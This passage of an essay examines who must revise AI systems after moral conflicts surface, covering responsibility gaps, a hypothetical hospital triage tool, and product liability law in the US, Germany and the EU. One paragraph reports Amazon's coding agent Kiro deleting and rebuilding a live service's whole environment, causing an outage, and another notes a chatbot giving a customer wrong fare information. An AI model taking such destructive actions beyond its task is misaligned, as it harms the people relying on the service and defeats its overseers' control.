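OpenAI's treatment of teenagers is an example of such a choice. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17 and cited developmental science as their basis. eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* reports that the principles put safety first even where this may conflict with the chatbot's core functions. A 16-year-old who wants the same freedom as an adult loses something under this ranking, which OpenAI has publicly acknowledged and explained. The company returned to the issue in August 2026, adding guidance on how models should relate to teenagers. The timing of the principles reflects less well on OpenAI, because they followed lawsuits and pressure from lawmakers and bereaved parents.

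A written ranking must also describe what the system does. When Mahajan and colleagues put a model's own stated ranking of 16 values into its instructions, its choices did not reliably move closer to that ranking, and many models' choices moved further from it.

### Whether this excuses inaction

A developer could easily abuse this by presenting a fixable conflict as a clash of ultimate values. Almost any conflict can be made to look like one if it is described in general enough terms, and publishing a page of reasons costs much less than adding a new sensor. Cruise, for example, might have announced that it had weighed clear roads against the safety of trapped pedestrians, explained how it balanced them, and promised to review the decision in a year.

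Cruise, however, could not have shown that the aims were incompatible, because pausing for a remote operator would have served both. Whoever says that a conflict can't be repaired should have to prove it. Chouldechova's identity provides such a proof because it includes every quantity involved and shows which one the developer can't control. Conflicts in language models can rarely be expressed as an equation, so any claim of incompatibility there is provisional, and the developer has to keep looking for better wording and new options.

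Even when two requirements are proven incompatible, improving the system can reduce the harm. If the tool in the example had a PPV of 95% instead of 80%, the false positive rates would be about 4% for group A and 1% for group B. The ratio would still be four to one, but the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to about 3, and far fewer people would be jailed by mistake.

Leaving a system unchanged is also a choice. A court that keeps its present tool is choosing rates of 20% and 5%, and keeping a model that defaults to inaction means choosing to leave someone without an answer they needed. The existing weighting therefore needs a justification as much as any replacement does.

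The developer usually judges its own claim, which weakens this reply. Outsiders could argue about COMPAS only because ProPublica had published the scores and two-year outcomes of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida. If a developer publishes its reasons but not its error rates, nobody else can tell whether revision could remove the conflict.

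## Who must revise the system

Cruise wrote its cars' software, ran the taxis and collected the driving data, so it was clearly the company that should revise the software after the 2023 collision. For many other systems, different companies do these jobs. One company trains a language model, a second builds a product on it and a third uses the product. The third company's staff are often the first to notice problems. When a moral conflict arises in the product's use, each company can truthfully say that the others contributed to it.

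### Five grounds for the duty

Somebody might have the duty to revise a system for any of five reasons:

- They caused the risk, for example by designing or releasing the system.
- They are able to change it.
- They know about the conflict.
- They profit from the system.
- They hold a role that brings the duty with it, such as safety engineer or medical director.

Different parties may contribute to a harm, profit from the system, know about its flaws and be able to change it. In the Cruise case, the Nissan's driver had helped to cause the harm, General Motors stood to profit from the taxis, and only Cruise could change the software. The researchers who audited OpenAI's Model Spec knew of five inconsistencies that only OpenAI could remove.

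Ability matters most, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and the relevant kind of ability includes permission as well as skill. Engineers at a rival company might have been able to write a better pullover routine, but they had no access to Cruise's cars and no right to alter them. The duty to make a particular correction begins when those able to make it learn that it is needed, although a developer who avoided finding out can't plead ignorance. People who know about a conflict but can't change the system have a smaller duty, to tell whoever can, as the auditors of the Model Spec did.

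The other three grounds matter mainly for deciding who pays. Suppose a company buys a bankrupt developer's navigation software and then finds a moral conflict in it. The buyer did not cause the conflict but must correct it, because nobody else can now rewrite the code. It may have a claim against the former owners for the expense. Separating the question of who should act from the question of who should pay resolves much of the disagreement between the grounds, though some remains where several parties could each make part of the correction.

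### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have mostly discussed whom to blame when an autonomous system does harm, rather than who must revise it. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may be to blame when the machine can learn. *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) quotes his description of a growing class of cases where "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. This problem is called the responsibility gap. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022), Matthias presented it as a dilemma in which society must either use such machines and accept that nobody will answer for some of what they do, or give up their benefits.

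The argument relies on two conditions for blame that go back to Aristotle. The control condition is that the person had enough control over what happened. The epistemic condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what was likely to follow. Machine learning weakens both, because developers do not write the rule that produced the harmful act and often can't predict the act. Blaming the machine achieves nothing, since it has no grasp of moral reasons. In *Mind the Gap: Autonomous Systems, the Responsibility Gap, and Moral Entanglement*, Goetze (2022) compares blaming the machine to the Persian king Xerxes having the sea whipped for bad weather.

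Large organisations make responsibility harder to assign, a difficulty the political philosopher Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a result that no one's share seems large enough to blame them for it. For a language model, the contributors include the people who gathered the data, designed the training, ran the tests and approved the release.

Both conditions concern the time before the harm. Once somebody reports a conflict, the developer knows about it and can usually retrain the system, add a rule or withdraw it. The gap therefore affects blame for the first harm more than the duty to prevent a second.

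Matthias's worry partly applies to the future too, because a retrained model may also behave in ways that nobody predicted. This limits what a developer can promise, but the developer still has a duty to make a serious attempt to correct the system, check the result, and restrict the system if the attempt fails.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the responsibility gap consists of four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Danaher classes the first three as backward-looking and the fourth as forward-looking. A European Commission report that Danaher summarises describes a gap similar to the fourth, the "obligation gap", which is the danger that nobody has the duty to make sure a machine avoids or minimises harm.

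For correcting moral conflicts, the gap that matters is the lack of anyone responsible for making the correction. This can happen even when the machine is well understood, since three companies may each understand a conflict and assume that another will deal with it. This gap is easier to close than a gap in guilt because the companies can agree in advance that one of them will make corrections, but can't fairly agree in advance that one of them will be guilty.

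### Specifications that need amending

Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, trace the problem of blame back to the way people design autonomous systems. The team, which included engineers, a hospital doctor, a lawyer and a philosopher, described three gaps:

- The semantic gap is the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its explicit specification says.
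- The responsibility gap is the difference between helping to cause an outcome and having the kind of control over it that makes blame fair.
- The liability gap is the risk that injured people bear their own losses because the law can't place the cost on the maker, operator or user.

All three arise because the setting is unpredictable, the system is complex, and people transfer decisions to machines.

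One of the team's examples is AI Clinician, experimental software that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for intensive-care patients with sepsis. Working in four-hour steps, it uses 48 variables from the electronic record to assign each patient to one of 750 states. The designers intended it to help cure the patient, but they could specify only a preference for actions likely to move the patient towards higher-scoring states. The record does not capture everything about a patient's fluids, so the software may recommend more fluid for someone who a doctor at the bedside can see already has too much.

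The semantic gap hides moral conflicts as well as defects, because designers can't rank two requirements for a situation they haven't imagined. They also can't close the gap permanently before release. Medical opinion on sepsis, for example, has been moving from fluids towards vasopressors, so a specification can be right when doctors start using the system and wrong a few years later. Burton and colleagues therefore expect developers to keep amending specifications after deployment, as they learn how systems behave "in the wild". Much of what developers need to learn happens at the bedside, so a duty to amend the specification is of little use unless somebody at the hospital also has a duty to report it.

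An organisation that does not pay for a repeated harm has less reason to revise the system that causes it, though its moral duty is the same. In English law, a hospital is liable for the negligence of a doctor it employs even if the hospital itself did nothing wrong. Software is not a legal person and can't be negligent, so a hospital that replaces a doctor's decision with a program reduces some of its liability at the patient's expense. Claims against the manufacturer, which often depend on who controlled the product when the fault arose, make up only part of the difference.

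### Developers who are bound without being at fault

Goetze accepts that nobody may be to blame for what an autonomous system does, but argues that its developers still have duties. The argument starts from ordinary life. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, the parents are not to blame, but we expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. Parents who only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, would misunderstand what being a parent involves. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everybody tells him it was not his fault, but we would find it odd if he felt no more involved than a passer-by.

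Goetze uses the term moral entanglement for cases where the boundary between one's own agency and the behaviour of someone or something else is unclear. Developers are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data, set the goals that training rewards, and decide when training is complete. When a system does harm, its developers take on some of the duties that a guilty person would have. Goetze's list includes apologising, offering compensation, explaining what happened, and adjusting the system to prevent similar incidents, which is the duty to correct.

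Goetze's argument is a good answer to a developer who thinks that "nobody could have foreseen it" ends the matter. It also shows why an explanation and an apology may still be due after an update has solved the technical problem. It is less helpful for deciding who must write the update. In Goetze's main example, a military drone kills a child, and the engineers, soldiers and politicians are all entangled. To single out the engineers, Goetze adds that computing professionals are usually in the best position to anticipate and correct harmful behaviour, which again bases the duty on ability.

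The theory also makes the duty stronger the more the connection matters to a person's identity. That seems right for parents, but an engineer who regards the work as just a job should not owe the public less than a colleague who sees it as a calling. Goetze is also concerned with harm that has already happened, whereas audits and stress tests can reveal a conflict before anyone is hurt. At that point, knowing about the conflict and being able to correct it are enough to create a duty.

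### Duties of deployers and users

Other philosophers assign responsibility to the people who put a machine to work, and Danaher describes several of their accounts. Sven Nyholm argues that people can be responsible for machines they supervise and direct, much as they can be for people whose work they supervise. Ezio Di Nucci argues that delegating a decision does not reduce one's responsibility for it. On his view, hospital managers who let a machine divide a budget between treatments are as responsible for a bad result as if they had divided the budget themselves.

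A Canadian tribunal reached a similar conclusion in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal held the airline liable for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt C$812 (Medsker and Virmani, 2026, *The accountability vacuum*).

These arguments are persuasive about an organisation that deploys a system, such as a hospital, because it chooses where the system runs and can stop using it. They are much less persuasive about an individual, such as a nurse on a night shift, though the word "user" covers both. The researcher M. C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Danaher notes that such people typically have no say in how the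 system is designed or run.

Under the user-centred accounts, the deployer has a duty to monitor the system, report conflicts, and restrict or suspend its use. For an individual user, these accounts support little more than a duty to report conflicts and to intervene where that is realistic. Porter and colleagues suggest that users also share with engineers a duty to give good examples to systems that learn from use.

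### Gaps worth keeping, and the claim that there are none

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are good because they can reduce the suffering caused by tragic choices, which are roughly the same as genuine dilemmas. A doctor with time to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, faces such a choice. Danaher says people can cope by persuading themselves that the choice is not tragic, handing it to somebody else, or making it and living with the consequences. Handing it to another person moves the burden to them, as when Facebook employs moderators to look at traumatic material so that others need not see it. A machine feels no distress, so there is less suffering if we let it make some tragic choices and do not then search for a person to hold responsible.

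Danaher's argument directly challenges the duty to correct because it concerns future responsibility as well as blame. Much of the benefit is supposed to come from people being able to say that the choice is not theirs.

But Danaher argues that we should delegate a choice only if it is really tragic and we are confident that the machine is reliable and takes account of the moral trade-off. Settings change after release, so somebody has to keep checking both conditions and revise or withdraw the machine when either fails. Danaher's argument can therefore relieve a doctor of the individual decision, but somebody still has a duty to maintain the system that makes it.

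Critics worry about "agency laundering", in which an organisation hides its part in an outcome behind a machine. In their example, Facebook promised to change its practices after its system had enabled antisemitic advertising, but denied responsibility and pointed to the complexity of its algorithms. Danaher replies that nobody should have been held responsible for a truly tragic choice in the first place, and that insurance funds could compensate people who suffer unexpected harm. This reply depends on the choice being tragic, and the organisation that benefits from calling it tragic will often be the one doing so. The organisation must therefore show that the choice was tragic, just as a developer who says that a conflict can't be repaired must show that it can't.

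Danaher adds that, for tragic choices, an opaque system may sometimes be better than one that reveals how it weighs values. But a developer has a duty to reconsider that weighting, and it can't do so if it can't say what the weighting is.

Others deny that there is a responsibility gap. In Danaher's summary, Daniel Tigard argues that there is no gap whether or not we can trace a machine's act to a person. If we can, that person is responsible. If we can't, there is no suitable target for blame, and it is a mistake to demand one. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) likewise attributes the problem to how we think about responsibility, not to advanced technology. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the present concept defective and proposes splitting it into two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Medsker and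 Virmani argue that any "decision" by an AI agent depends on permissions, training and deployment that people chose, and that calling the agent autonomous draws attention away from those choices.

Tigard may well be right about blame, but someone who has just been injured also needs an assurance that it won't happen again, and that assurance does not depend on finding anyone guilty.

### Whether a developer may settle a moral conflict

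The developer is often the party most able to revise a system, but that does not give it the right to decide what the revision should be. Suppose the law requires drivers to stop at stop signs and forbids them to stop in front of military bases. A local agency then puts up a stop sign in front of a base. The developer of a driverless car could program it to obey either law, but Wright (2022) uses this example in *Rightful Machines* to argue that the choice belongs to a legislature or a court.

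The argument comes from Kant. People are moral equals, so no person or group has a natural authority to decide what rights others have. When people disagree about their rights, only public institutions that act for all of them can settle the matter without wronging anyone. If two legal duties conflict, enforcing either is arbitrary until such an institution has revised them. Resolving the conflict matters more than how the institution resolves it, and different jurisdictions may resolve it differently. Popular opinion can't replace this process. Participants in the Moral Machine experiment generally preferred to spare people of higher status, and a car built to satisfy them would fail to treat people as equals.

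In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright argues that a program should expose a contradiction between two duties so that somebody has to resolve it, rather than reason around it as some systems of logic allow. Two laws may conflict, for example, when a minor kills someone intentionally, if one requires courts to punish all intentional killers and the other forbids them to punish minors. A court can exempt minors from the first law, exempt intentional killings from the second, or declare which law has priority. Each option produces an amended rule that people can read and challenge, unlike an engineer's quiet adjustment to a setting.

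Wright's argument concerns only duties that the law can enforce. Wright's earlier thesis, also called *Rightful Machines* (2018), exempts conflicts between purely ethical obligations from the demand for consistency. OpenAI therefore needs no statute to decide how its models should balance warmth against candour. A developer also needs no statute where reasonable people agree. Nobody defends driving off with a person under the car, so Cruise was free to correct that by itself. The argument applies with full force to conflicts over people's rights where reasonable people disagree, such as who should stay in jail or wait longest for a doctor.

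One argument for letting developers act first is that a legislature may need years to resolve such a conflict, while the system goes on acting every day. Leaving the system alone keeps a ranking of values that the legislature did not choose either. On this view, a developer should make an interim correction, preferably one it can easily reverse, and publish it. It should then refer the question to a public body and adopt whatever that body decides.

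Wright's theory allows for an interim choice. When a runaway trolley must kill either one person or five, and the law has not settled what its driver should do, Wright thinks it rational to fall back on minimising harm. To make an interim choice less one-sided, Burton and colleagues suggest involving people who have technical and practical experience and would not gain personally from any particular answer. These people would test their judgments about borderline cases against their principles and revise either until the two fit together. Burton and colleagues proposed this procedure for the design stage, ideally under a regulator's supervision, but it would work equally well for correcting a deployed system.

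Interim measures tend to become permanent. If a correction works tolerably, neither the developer nor the legislature has much reason to revisit it, and a company with customers in fifty countries will in effect have set the rule for all of them. Developers could reduce this danger by giving each interim correction an expiry date and letting deployers adjust it to local law. Where the stakes are high and people can manage without the system for a while, suspending it may be better than ranking the conflicting values on everyone's behalf.

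### A triage tool with three parties

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a tool that reads the intake nurse's notes and proposes the order in which doctors should see patients. A small firm built the tool on a general language model rented from a large developer. After four months, nurses notice that frail older patients with vague complaints, such as "feeling unwell", often wait seven or eight hours because new arrivals with clearer symptoms keep going ahead of them. Most of the new arrivals are more urgent when they come in, but some of the older patients get worse in the waiting room, and two have collapsed there.

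The tool faces two requirements: to send the most urgent patient to the doctor first, and to leave nobody waiting so long that they come to harm unnoticed. On a busy night it can't meet both. Each organisation has some power over this:

| | Can detect | Can change | Can suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Long waits and harm among its own patients | Staffing, checks in the waiting room, local settings | Its own use of the tool, at once |
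| Tool firm | Patterns across hospitals, if they share their records | The tool's instructions, ranking rules and alerts | The tool, at every hospital |
| Model developer | Similar errors in other products, but little about patients | The model and its specification | Access to the model, for every product built on it |

Investigation shows that the problem has three parts. The first is a defect in the model, which treats short notes as a sign of mild illness. The second is a shortage of options, because the tool ranks each patient only once, on arrival, and can't detect that someone is getting worse. The firm and the hospital can ease this shortage if the firm adds an alert after two hours and the hospital assigns a nurse to respond to it. The third is a real conflict that remains after these changes, because a nurse who rechecks people in the waiting room is not assessing new arrivals.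 Someone has to decide how much longer new arrivals should wait so that the patients already waiting are safer.

The hospital should act first, because it can act the same day. It can stop using the tool's ranking for patients with vague complaints and have a nurse recheck everyone who has waited two hours. It owes the firm prompt notice and the relevant records, including waiting times, outcomes and every case where a nurse overrode the tool, with patients' names removed.

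The firm then has the main duty to revise, since it can make the smallest change that would be enough. It must also warn the other hospitals that use the tool, whose patients face the same risk even if nobody there has noticed, and tell every hospital plainly how the tool now weighs urgency against waiting time. The health authority, or whichever public body sets clinical standards, should choose that weighting instead of the firm, because it is a question about patients' rights on which reasonable people disagree. Until that body decides, the hospital's clinicians should set an interim weighting and publish it.

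The developer is furthest from the patients, but it has duties to the firm. It should provide a way to report such problems, an honest account of what the model does badly, and advance notice of new versions, because a new version may change the order of patients in ways the firm has not tested. It may reasonably decline to retrain a general model if the firm can solve the problem with a better instruction, but it has to say so quickly, or the firm may wait months for a correction that isn't coming. If the developer finds that its model underrates short notes in other products too, it should correct the model.

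If one party does nothing, the others' duties grow. A hospital whose supplier ignores its reports can't rewrite the tool, so it has to restrict the tool or stop using it. A firm that knows a hospital is ignoring its warnings may have to withdraw the tool from that hospital, but it should give staff enough notice to go back to ranking patients themselves, since a sudden shutdown on a crowded night could do more harm than a poor ranking. Statutes on AI and medical devices already impose some duties on "providers" and "deployers", but the three parties should also settle their duties, and who pays for them, by contract before the tool goes into use. Without such an agreement, the problem of many hands returns, and each party waits for another to act.

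### Staff who correct the system without being able to change it

The nurses in this example have probably been solving the problem quietly for weeks, by looking round the waiting room and moving people up the list. Medsker and Virmani argue that the reliability of supposedly autonomous systems typically depends on work like this, for which the system gets the credit. When such workers report errors, their employers tend to treat the reports as training data for the system rather than as professional judgment.

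Relying on workers to catch a system's errors is unfair to them and delays correction. If nurses catch nine out of ten bad rankings, the tool looks reliable in the hospital's figures, and nobody sees a reason to revise it. When they miss the tenth, an inquiry may find that a nurse failed to override the tool.

Medsker and Virmani describe a similar case at Amazon, although it involved a defect and no obvious moral conflict. In December 2025 the company's coding agent, Kiro, was supposed to fix a fault in a live service but instead deleted and rebuilt the service's whole environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed this to user error because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Permissions do matter, but Amazon had also never extended its rule that two people must approve such changes to AI agents, and an engineer could not have fixed that omission alone.

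Medsker and Virmani think human oversight is real only if the person knows why the system proposes an action and whether the action is reversible, has enough time to judge it, and has a power to refuse that is built into the system. A triage nurse, for example, would need to see the reasons for a ranking and be able to change it immediately, without a manager's approval. Few nurses with a full waiting room have time to judge each ranking, so an override button alone makes them responsible for decisions they have little control over.

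Medsker and Virmani treat these workers mainly as people to protect, not as the ones who owe the correction. That is largely right, but a nurse who sees a pattern of dangerous waits has a duty to report it. In turn, the hospital must tell the nurse what it did about the report and protect the nurse from blame for outcomes the nurse could not have prevented. It should also count overrides and review them every week, because a rising number is probably the earliest evidence that the tool needs revising.

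## Product liability after sale: warning, updating and recall

The moral duty to correct a system begins when somebody learns of a conflict, which may be years after release. Courts applying product liability law, which compensates people hurt by defective products, have traditionally asked whether the product was defective when it left the maker. If it was not, the later invention of a safer design does not make the maker liable.

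This rule makes more sense for a ladder, which the maker will probably never see again, than for a robot that receives new software every month. Courts and legislatures have made exceptions, though most of the American ones come from cases about cars and machinery.

### The duty to warn in American law

In the leading early case, the Supreme Court of Michigan held in 1959 that General Motors had a duty to warn people who had already bought one of its cars about a dangerous brake defect, which the company had learned of shortly after putting the car on the market.

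Two later lawsuits over the same farm machine, the Wil-Rich cultivator, tested how far this duty goes. The cultivator's wings fold upright for transport and are held up by hydraulic cylinders and a lock pin. If the hydraulics weren't holding, a wing would fall on anyone who pulled out the pin while standing under it. Wil-Rich heard of an injury in 1983, the same year a competitor, Deere & Company, began a programme to fit safety latches to similar machines that farmers already owned. Wil-Rich did not begin a similar programme until 1994.

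In 1990 a cultivator's wing fell on Ryan Patton, whose father had bought the machine 13 years earlier. In *Patton v. Hutchinson Wil-Rich Mfg. Co.* (1993), the Supreme Court of Kansas kept the traditional rule for strict liability, which is liability without fault. But it recognised a duty to warn after sale in negligence, which depends on whether the maker behaved reasonably. The duty applies if the defect existed from the start but was unforeseeable, the defect threatens life, and the maker can readily trace the buyers.

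Leo Lovick, an experienced Iowa farmer, was under another Wil-Rich wing when it fell in May 1993. A jury awarded about $2 million. In *Lovick v. Wil-Rich* (1999), the Supreme Court of Iowa agreed that a maker can owe a warning after sale but ordered a new trial. The judge had instructed the jury as if tracing the owners of old machines were no harder than putting a label on a new one. The court adopted section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of American law that courts may follow but don't have to. Under section 10, a seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after sale if a reasonable person in its position would have warned. That requires four things:

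- The product is dangerous enough to create a substantial risk of injury or property damage, and the seller knows this or "reasonably should know" it.
- The seller can identify those who need the warning and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
- The seller can communicate the warning effectively, and the people who get it can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

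This duty can arise whether or not the product was defective when sold, according to the Restatement's commentary, which the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire quoted in *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012). It is therefore wider than the Kansas rule and more useful for moral conflicts, because a developer that ranked two requirements reasonably, given what it knew at release, may still owe its users a warning once it learns how the ranking works in practice.

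*Jenks* also shows how a company can be told of a danger without acting on it. Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell from the back of a golf car made by Textron. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently never passed the letter on, and the warnings appeared only in 2008. The court let Jenks's claim go forward. A developer whose support staff log complaints that its safety engineers never read is in much the same position.

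Some states reject the duty altogether. *Jablonski v. Ford Motor Co* (2011) concerned a fatal accident in which a car's fuel tank exploded. The Illinois Supreme Court overturned a $43 million verdict and refused to require warnings or retrofits after sale, according to the National Law Review. Manufacturers fear an obligation with no end date. *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* (Ross, 2003) quotes the two professors who drafted the Restatement calling post-sale warnings a "monster duty".

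### Why American courts rarely require a recall

Section 11 of the Restatement covers recalls and is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government body had ordered the recall under a safety statute or the seller had started one voluntarily, and the seller then acted unreasonably. Bexis (2024), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend manufacturers, lists decisions from more than thirty states that refuse to extend liability further. The blog is partisan, and many of the decisions are federal courts' predictions of state law, but the pattern is clear. Bexis mentions only one contrary decision, from Georgia, which that state's supreme court later disapproved.

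The Restatement's commentary gives two reasons for limiting the duty to recall. Manufacturers would face incalculable costs if every improvement in safety triggered a recall, and government agencies are better placed than juries to gather data on what a recall would do. The cost argument is much weaker when the manufacturer can send a correction to every unit overnight. The argument about agencies still holds, and it applies rather well to moral conflicts, because withdrawing a robot that sometimes lets people fall may leave them with no help at all. Where reasonable people disagree about rights, Wright's argument for leaving the ranking to public institutions supports the same conclusion.

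In *Adams v. Genie Industries* (2010), one of the cases that Bexis cites, New York's highest court observed that the plaintiff wanted a lift truck recalled for the same reasons that it should never have been sold. A recall claim adds little there, because the injured person can sue over the original design. It would matter most where the product was reasonable when sold and the problem emerged later, as when a developer discovers a new moral conflict after deployment. American law mostly imposes only a duty to warn on that developer, and Illinois does not impose even that. Section 11 also has an awkward side effect, since a company that begins a voluntary recall can be liable for conducting it carelessly, while a company that never begins one avoids that liability.

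### The German duty to keep watching

In German law, the manufacturer's duty starts earlier, with finding out whether its product causes harm. In 1981 the Federal Court of Justice held, in a case about the fungicide benomyl, that a manufacturer must inform itself about harmful effects of its product in use and continually follow scientific and technical progress in its field. Schwenzer's *Rückruf- und Warnpflichten des Warenherstellers* states that lawyers have generally accepted this product-monitoring duty (*Produktbeobachtungspflicht*) as a separate duty since that decision at the latest. Section 10 is similar in that it holds a seller responsible for what it should have known, but the German rule directly requires the manufacturer to investigate.

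In 2008 the same court was more cautious about what a maker must do about a danger, in a case on nursing beds whose design endangered patients' lives. According to DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's public accident insurers, the maker had refused to pay for modifications, so a care insurer had the beds modified and sued for the cost. The court ruled against the insurer, holding that the maker had to counter the danger in a suitable way but did not have to retrofit the beds. *Pflicht zum Rückruf fehlerhafter Produkte*, an article on recall duties, explains that the maker owed only a warning in this case, and that several lower courts had earlier been open to a duty to recall.

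A warning was of some use in that case because the insurer, once it knew of the danger, could hire someone to modify the beds. A robot's owner usually can't hire anyone to rewrite its software, so an owner who receives only a warning must either live with the danger or switch the robot off. If the maker has to counter the danger "in a suitable way", an update will often be the suitable way when only the maker can change the software.

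### How data and control enlarge the duty

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues in *Proximity-Driven Liability* (2013) that such duties will grow as companies stay in closer touch with what they sell. The Restatement's commentary describes warning past buyers as "daunting" and refers to "potentially crushing burdens". Smith replies that these concerns partly reflect products and practices from before the modern web. Many companies now know who uses their products and how, can reach those users at any time, and can alter the products remotely. Smith calls this combination of information, access and control "proximity".

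The argument requires no change in the wording of the law. If a robot reports its falls and near-falls to its maker, the maker knows of the risk, has a list of users, and can put a warning on each robot's screen at almost no cost. Three of the four conditions in section 10, which protected Wil-Rich to some extent, become easy to meet, and the burden in the fourth nearly disappears. A maker with control over the robot may also be able to update it, so a jury may wonder why the maker sent a warning about a danger it could have removed. Smith predicts that proximity "could" expand these duties, but the many decisions against recall suggest that American courts will be slow to recognize a duty to update.

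Smith expects companies to collect more data rather than less, because a company that is unsure of its liability may want more information and control to manage the risk. This in turn increases what courts can expect of it. The phrase "reasonably should know" also limits how much a company can gain by collecting less data to avoid knowing about problems. But remote access can do damage. An Apple update in 2007 disabled iPhones that their owners had unlocked, and in 2009 Amazon deleted copies of *1984* from customers' Kindles. Data collection also raises moral concerns. The best evidence about night-time falls would be video from people's bedrooms, so a maker with a duty to monitor its robots should look for something less intrusive, such as a count of refusals and falls.

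### The European Union's new directive

In the EU, continuing control is now part of the legal test under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive of 1985. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and proving it is excessively difficult for technical reasons.

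The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so a robot sold in November 2026 stays under the old law. The original text covered products from after 9 December, while the old directive covered those from before that date, so neither applied to products first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* fixed this by changing the date to 8 December. Member states have until 9 December to write the new rules into national law, and Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* describes them as "racing" to do so. If a state is late, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company.

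Software counts as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including, under Article 7(2)(c), the effect of any ability to go on learning or acquire new features after release. A recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. A manufacturer therefore cannot defeat a claim for compensation by arguing that the machine taught itself the behaviour, even if the responsibility gap leaves no one to blame.

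A manufacturer has control if it supplies or authorises components, updates or modifications. On the directive's wording, the mere ability to supply updates seems to be enough, so a company could not end its control just by ceasing to send them. Control matters in three ways:

- The court can judge the product as it was when it left the manufacturer's control, which may be years after the sale.
- The manufacturer can't escape by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was its software, an update, a connected service, a substantial modification, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.
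- The manufacturer can plead that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, but for a product under its control that plea extends to the period of control. It becomes hard to sustain once reports of the problem come in. Member states may also abolish this defence, within limits.

These liability rules require a manufacturer that leaves a dangerous product uncorrected to compensate the people the product injures, but they do not require an update. Forcing the manufacturer to act is up to regulators. A company can also release a better version of its robot without that alone making the older ones defective.

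The directive covers only death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, except the product itself and property used only for work; and loss or corruption of data not used for work. An injured person has three years to sue after learning, or having reason to learn, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. All claims expire ten years after the product was placed on the market, or after 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear.

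The directive's application to language models is less clear. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, gives the example of a feverish person who asks a chatbot on their phone for medical advice. The phone's maker would not be liable, and because information is not a product under the directive, a claim over bad advice may fall outside it.

American law is even less settled. The Restatement's definition of a product centres on tangible goods, and in 2013 Smith called software only "arguably" a product. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims over her son's death go ahead against the maker of a chatbot app. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. This preliminary ruling by a trial court doesn't bind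 other courts. If they adopt the distinction, the way a model ranks two conflicting rules could well count as design, and a particular answer as expression.

### Products that learn, and the ten-year limit

Izquierdo Grau argues that when a product becomes dangerous through what it learns after release, the manufacturer should be liable if it still controls the product. Faulty learning may come from outdated data, from an algorithm that chooses badly between options, or from a new function that the product performs poorly. A manufacturer with control can correct the data, improve the algorithm or prepare the product better. If somebody else substantially modifies the product without the manufacturer's authorisation, that person becomes liable as a manufacturer. This agrees with the moral argument that the duty to revise a system belongs mainly to whoever can revise it.

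The ten-year limit can bar a claim for harm caused by a recent update. Suppose a company sells a robot in January 2027 and updates it in December 2036, and the update causes the robot to injure its owner in March 2037. The claim has already expired, even though the behaviour that caused the injury is only three months old. Izquierdo Grau points out that the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life, so the duty to keep a robot safe can outlast liability for failing to do so. The European Law Institute had proposed lifting the limit for damage caused by machine learning unless the manufacturer could prove that the defect was there from the start, but the legislators did not adopt this.

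The limit restarts after a substantial modification. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and if it also creates a new hazard, alters the existing one or increases the risk. Some moral corrections might qualify. For example, an update that makes a robot hold people it used to leave alone prevents some falls but creates a risk of bruises. Izquierdo Grau also sees a case for keeping the limit, because digital products become obsolete quickly and insurers need a date after which claims stop. Quick obsolescence is plausible for phones, but people may well keep an expensive care robot for longer than ten years.

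Izquierdo Grau's proposal to confine the learning criterion to generative AI is less convincing. Many generative models stay fixed after release until the developer changes them, while some much simpler systems, such as a thermostat that adapts to a household's habits, keep learning. Article 7(2)(c) refers to an ability to learn, regardless of the type of AI.

### A home-care robot and a refusal

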